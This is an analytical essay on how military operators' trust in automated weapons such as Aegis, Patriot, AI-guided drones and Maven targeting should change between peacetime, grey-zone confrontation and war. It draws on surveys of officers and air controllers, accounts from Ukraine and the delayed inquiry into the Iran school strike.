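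Nobody outside the government can yet judge how the military has assigned responsibility. KEYT reports that the Pentagon gave the inquiry into the Iran school strike to a general outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. Members of Congress said that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) covered their demands in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. By contrast, the Pentagon published its investigation of the Vincennes disaster less than seven weeks after it happened.

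The delay affects what operators can learn as well as whether anyone is punished. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what made the decision. An inquiry is one of the few ways Maven's users can learn that a target they approved was a school. Without its findings, they cannot know whether to be more suspicious of the age of the data, how the software ranks targets or their own reviews.

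## Trust in peacetime, in confrontations short of war, and in war

Montgomery opens her paper with an imaginary attack. The destroyer USS Nitze is sailing near Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese base in the South China Sea, to show that the United States does not recognise China's claims to the surrounding waters. A salvo of Chinese missiles approaches at three times the speed of sound. Aegis could respond by itself, but the crew has set it to wait for permission, as is normal on a peacetime patrol. When the alarm sounds, the ship has less than five seconds left, and it fires its own missiles too late.

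The story introduces an argument about how trust should change with the level of conflict:

1. In peacetime, policy, doctrine and operators' own preferences lead crews to trust people over machines.
2. In war, crews expect to come under attack and need the machine's speed to survive, so they trust the machine. Montgomery's example is Patriot in 2003.
3. If the machine behaves unpredictably or unreliably in war, crews should go back to trusting people.
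4. In the grey zone, an attack can come as fast as in war, so commanders should encourage crews to trust the machine.
5. However, a machine's mistake in the grey zone could start a war, and civilians are hard to tell from combatants there. The rules of engagement should therefore direct crews to trust people.

The advice for the grey zone contradicts itself. Montgomery presents this as a dilemma between protecting civilians and defending the ship, but she concludes in favour of building trust in the machine.

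The exception for unreliable machines also weakens the claim that the level of conflict determines trust. During the invasion of Iraq, commanders told Patriot crews not to use fully automatic modes after the third friendly fire incident, although Montgomery describes the physical threat as still very real. The system's mistakes changed practice while the level of conflict stayed the same.

### Twenty-five seconds

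How much a person's approval costs depends partly on when the radar first detects the missile, which Montgomery's story leaves out. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. A radar at height *h* can see a missile at height *m* (both in metres) from roughly

4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres.

A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is 25 kilometres away. At Mach 3, the missile would reach the ship in about 25 seconds.

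The crew cannot use all of them. Suppose the system needs five seconds to establish and label the track, and the ship's interceptors average one kilometre a second. They must hit the missile at least three kilometres away to keep the wreckage from reaching the ship. If the first interceptor misses, the ship needs two seconds to detect the miss and fire again.

| Seconds after detection | Distance of missile | Event |
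|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 km | Radar detects the missile |
| 5 | 20 km | System has labelled the track, and in automatic mode it fires |
| 9 | 16 km | Last chance to fire and still have time for a second shot after a miss |
| 19 | 6 km | Last chance to fire at all |
| 25 | 0 km | Missile hits the ship |

A person who approves the launch within four seconds of the label leaves the ship time for two attempts to intercept the missile. Taking ten seconds leaves time for only one, and taking 15 seconds leaves time for none. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, independent of the other, the chance of stopping the missile is 91 per cent with two attempts and 70 per cent with one.

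The numbers are invented, and a real ship has other defences, such as guns and decoys. It could also make up for the lost attempt by firing two interceptors at once, though it would then run out of them sooner. But the calculation supports Montgomery's basic point that requiring permission can be fatal against a very fast, low missile. Against a missile at Mach 0.8, the same 25 kilometres would give the crew about a minute and a half, enough to check a track's speed and height and to call a nearby ship.

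### Should crews trust the machine in the grey zone?

A short time budget does not settle whether the system should fire by itself, because the track may not be a missile. Suppose a ten-second check reduces the chance of stopping a real missile by 21 percentage points, but catches half of the innocent aircraft that the system would otherwise have shot down. Let *p* be the chance that a track meeting the firing rule is a missile, *A* the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft and *M* the harm of losing the ship. The check prevents more harm than it causes when

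0.5 × (1 − *p*) × *A* > 0.21 × *p* × *M*.

If losing the ship is five times as bad as shooting down the aircraft, the check is worthwhile only when *p* is below 32 per cent. If shooting down the aircraft could start a war, and is therefore as bad as losing the ship, the check is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 70 per cent. The risk of escalation that Montgomery concedes is therefore a strong reason to keep a person in the loop, unless the firing rule picks out missiles very reliably. But losing a destroyer could also start a war, so the risk of escalation also counts against the check.

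Some firing rules should reliably distinguish missiles from aircraft. No airliner or fighter can fly at Mach 3 a few metres above the sea, so a captain could let Aegis fire automatically at tracks that do and require permission for everything else. This would resolve much of the dilemma, because the missiles that leave the least time to respond are also the easiest to tell from aircraft. Slower missiles look more like aircraft but leave more time to check, though the crew of USS Gettysburg still mistook a Navy jet for a missile.

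A narrow rule would not protect the ship from false tracks like those that Patriot computers displayed in 2003. An interceptor that Aegis fired at a false track might only fall into the sea, but near a Chinese base it could look like the start of an attack. In 2016, when the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence passed within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, China sent three warships and two fighters in response.

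Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, the act is unintended, as when a fault or a human error launches a missile. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not realise it is crossing a line its adversary considers important. Automatic mode mainly affects the risk of accidents. A captain who deliberately shoots down a drone, unaware that China would treat this as an act of war, escalates inadvertently, and keeping a person in the loop does not prevent this.

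Horowitz and colleagues think automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely. They also point out that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. But leaders usually had time to decide how to respond to those accidents, and they would have less if both sides' weapons reacted to each other automatically.

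A person must also decide whether to switch on automatic mode. Montgomery's interviewees expected a captain to do so only in mortal danger, and she asks how well a captain could recognise it. She cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. The captain of USS Sides, the frigate near Vincennes in 1988, later described how this could happen in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence messages predicted the worst every day, while trade and airline flights went on as usual. An officer who read the messages and never went on deck to look around could become "quite paranoid about threats that didn't exist".

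The same bias could therefore make a captain switch to automatic mode too early, and the system would then act on the mistake faster than a crew could. Montgomery recommends that commanders work out the conditions for switching, and practise applying them, well before they need to.

She also suggests using AI in the earlier stages of an attack, when people find, locate, track and choose a target, to build trust in machines at the moment of firing. Faster identification would leave the captain more of the 25 seconds, but the extra time helps only if she has something to check the label against.

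### Air controllers and drones

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports the largest survey that Montgomery cites. In 2014 and early 2015, about 450 American air controllers and fire observers from all the services read hypothetical scenarios and chose between crewed aircraft and armed drones. The controllers direct air strikes from the ground, and the observers help them locate targets.

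Most respondents preferred crewed aircraft, and the preference was strongest when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90 per cent chose crewed aircraft in those scenarios, according to a figure that Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) quote in their reply, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*.

This seems to contradict Montgomery, who expects danger to make people trust machines more, but the dangers are different. A ship's crew under missile attack mainly fears that the system will fail to fire. Soldiers who call in a strike close to their own position also fear that the weapon will hit them. Danger may therefore raise or lower trust in a machine, depending on which of its mistakes would kill the person relying on it.

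A person flew the drones in both the survey's scenarios and real life, so the survey also compared pilots in a cockpit with pilots at a remote control station. This makes the survey better evidence about whether soldiers want the pilot to share their danger than about whether they would trust a machine to decide.

Experience made surprisingly little difference. Respondents who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did not differ significantly from those who had not, and neither did those who had directed armed drones in combat. On average, drones made up 20 per cent of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Those with a higher share were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.31). Contact with drone crews, face to face or by phone, came closer to making a significant difference (*p* = 0.11). Among respondents with more contact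 than average, the shares who preferred drones or had no preference were twice as high. If the effect is real, controllers came to trust the drones partly by getting to know the people who flew them.

Anderson and eight co-authors, several of them drone pilots, objected to both the method and the conclusion. Each respondent had recommended others (a snowball sample), so the survey may have reached groups of friends with similar views. It included fire observers, who are not certified to direct air strikes. About half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, which they might favour over drones. The only armed drones respondents could have known were versions of the Predator.

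Anderson and colleagues also point to controllers' heavy use of drones against the Islamic State, since Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use an aircraft. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70 per cent of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at serious risk, and some were within 25 metres of those forces.

This reply is strong if trust means willingness to use something. It is weaker if trust is an attitude, because Anderson and colleagues also explain why a controller who would rather have a pilot overhead might still choose a drone. The Reaper's Hellfire missile has a small warhead, while the smallest guided bombs that fighters usually carry could kill friendly troops at that range.

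Some of the combat records also date from after the survey, so attitudes may have changed in between. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) predicted in its subtitle that troops would learn to trust drones. The fighting in Sirte and other cities suggests that troops learned to use them, but nobody repeated the survey to find out whether they still preferred crewed aircraft.

### Senior officers and AI-enabled weapons

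In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked more directly what makes American officers trust military AI. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for high command. According to his earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

Each officer read nine descriptions of an Army weapon or tool that used AI in a large war against a powerful enemy. A computer randomly varied nine features of each description, including how precise the system was, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Each average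 below covers all descriptions with a given feature, regardless of their other features.

| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and the system | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| American regulation | 0.66 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
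| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers' trust fell below the midpoint of the scale only for the system that killed the most civilians. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference, so fear of falling behind did not seem to increase the officers' trust in AI.

Moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, while moving from moderate to maximum precision raised it by 0.11. These figures don't show that civilian deaths matter three times as much as precision, because the descriptions ranged from almost no civilian deaths to more than a thousand but included no system that was less than moderately precise. A wider range of precision might have produced a larger effect.

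These results suggest that officers still care about morality and accountability when they imagine a major war. One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted international oversight to ensure that the military followed international law. Lushenko suggests that such oversight may also spread the blame when something goes wrong. If so, part of its appeal is that it makes each commander less accountable, although its supporters usually want it to increase accountability.

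However, every description was set in a large war, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers would have weighed these features differently in peacetime or the grey zone. Lushenko recommends that other researchers vary the type of conflict. He acknowledges that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His article presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the officers read about technology that Army forces used in battle.

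In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer training programmes. They trusted AI-enabled weapons more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. This matters because junior people often operate weapon consoles. The difference may reflect the cadets' generation or their lack of experience, and comparing the two groups at one point in time cannot show which.

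Officers' approval of a weapon is also separate from their trust in it. Soon after the first survey, Lushenko (2023) warned in the title of an article that American officers "can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies that they don't trust". A war could therefore lead officers to approve more automation while their trust stayed the same.

### What haste does to reliance

Time pressure is one reason crews might rely on a system more in war without trusting it more, as with the imagined Patriot operator who doubted a label but let her battery fire. Drawing on Hoff and Bashir's review, Navickienė (2026) writes in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces* that a very heavy workload weakens the link between trust and reliance. A crew's behaviour in combat should therefore reveal less about its trust than the same behaviour on a quiet patrol.

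Running out of time prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode, so researchers who tested only one mode could easily mistake the effect of time pressure for a change in trust.

Researchers could separate the effects of time pressure and danger by showing operators the same simulated tracks, giving them either 25 or 90 seconds to respond, and telling half of each group that the ship was at war. If only the deadline changed how often operators accepted the system's labels, time pressure would explain most of Montgomery's shift between peace and war. If being told the ship was at war had an effect even with 90 seconds to respond, something other than time pressure would have to explain that effect.

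### Drone pilots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given more people experience with partly automated weapons than any earlier war, but no published study seems to have measured Ukrainian drone operators' trust in them. The available accounts describe what the drones do and why operators use them.

Most Ukrainian drones were still under manual control in 2024. The analyst Kateryna Bondar found that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones that year, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). A drone with AI guidance can steer itself over the last 100 to 1,000 metres to its target, which helps when the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained, or when jamming cuts the radio link. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones with machine learning still generally need an operator for tasks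 such as identifying a target.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 about a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. His account shows that he needed the guidance, but not how much he trusted it.

Suppose a pilot hits 50 per cent of targets by hand when the radio link works and 10 per cent when the enemy jams it, while automatic guidance hits 40 per cent either way. A sensible pilot would fly by hand in peacetime and use the guidance under jamming in war. His estimate of the guidance would be the same in both cases, because jamming would reduce his accuracy without changing the machine's. In John Lee's pasteurisation experiments, people likewise handed over a task when they trusted the machine more than themselves. People can make this switch without a change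 in any of Montgomery's four factors.

A shortage of people may have a similar effect. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian developers want drones to take over more tasks so that pilots can focus on other things, which would help make up for Russia's larger forces. But even in a war for national survival, some developers want to automate only part of the job. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone technology company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed to Tesla's difficulty with self-driving cars despite its enormous resources.

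Navickienė's own study comes closer to measuring trust, but its subjects were six drone operators with experience in the armed forces of Lithuania, a country at peace. They wanted a stable radio and video link and assurance that the drone would return safely if it lost contact. Some also cared who had made the drone. Their trust fell most when something went wrong unexpectedly in a critical situation.

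That suggests one way war could lower trust. A drone that loses its link once a month in training might lose it several times a day under jamming, making it harder for an operator to predict. But she might also come to expect the jamming and learn how the drone behaves without a link. Six interviews cannot show which effect would be stronger, and Navickienė does not claim that her results apply to other armies.

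### Mistakes without an automated weapon

A fair judgment of automated weapons' wartime mistakes has to consider how often people make similar ones. During the war with Iran in 2026, Kuwaiti fighters reportedly shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. If the reports are right, trained pilots destroyed more allied aircraft than Patriot did during the invasion of Iraq.

This does not show that pilots are less reliable than Patriot. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each could have shot at. If one wrong identification led to all three losses, they would also be closer to one mistake than to three. Fighter pilots depend on radar, IFF and instructions from the ground, so even a human decision to fire may result from faulty equipment or a controller's error.

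Montgomery describes a decision in Afghanistan in 2008 that turned out better. After a bomb hit a vehicle in Lieutenant H. M. Denny's platoon, a helicopter crew asked permission to attack some men nearby. Denny gave permission, although he lacked the authority and nobody could answer his twelve questions in time. The men turned out to be insurgents. Montgomery thinks Denny was lucky, and warns against calling the decision right because of its result. The same caution applies to the F-15Es, since a pilot can make a reasonable decision on bad information and still kill an ally.

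### Which factors change with the level of conflict?

None of the evidence both compares levels of conflict and measures all four of Montgomery's factors.

| Evidence | Did the level of conflict vary? | What it suggests about the factors | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery's comparison of Aegis and Patriot | Yes, but so did the service and the weapon | Predictability mattered in war; a Navy captain's accountability stayed the same | Knowability and morality |
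| Macdonald and Schneider's survey | No, but the danger to ground troops did | Nothing about any one factor | All four |
| Lushenko's surveys | No, always a large war | Precision (part of predictability), morality and accountability mattered | Knowability, and any change from peacetime |
| Accounts from Ukraine | No, all from wartime | Reliance can rise for other reasons | All four |
| Navickienė's interviews | No | Predictability and knowing the drone's safety procedures mattered | Morality, accountability, and any change in war |
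| Loss of the F-15Es | No, a single wartime incident | Nothing about trust in automated weapons | All four |

Predictability has the best support, because jamming and unfamiliar attacks can make a system harder to predict in war, and operators seem to notice when it surprises them. But this would lower trust in war, and Montgomery expects trust to rise. Her claim therefore depends on crews giving some of the factors less weight when they are in danger, and no study here measures whether they do.

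The Navy may be able to study how trust changes between peacetime and war, because its ships in the Red Sea went from routine patrols to sustained combat with largely the same crews and equipment. Changes in reliance could be measured from the ships' records of when captains changed the system's mode and how often operators checked or corrected its labels. Interviews with the same sailors could help establish whether their trust had changed too. The Navy would need to hold those interviews soon, before the sailors move to other jobs and their memories fade.
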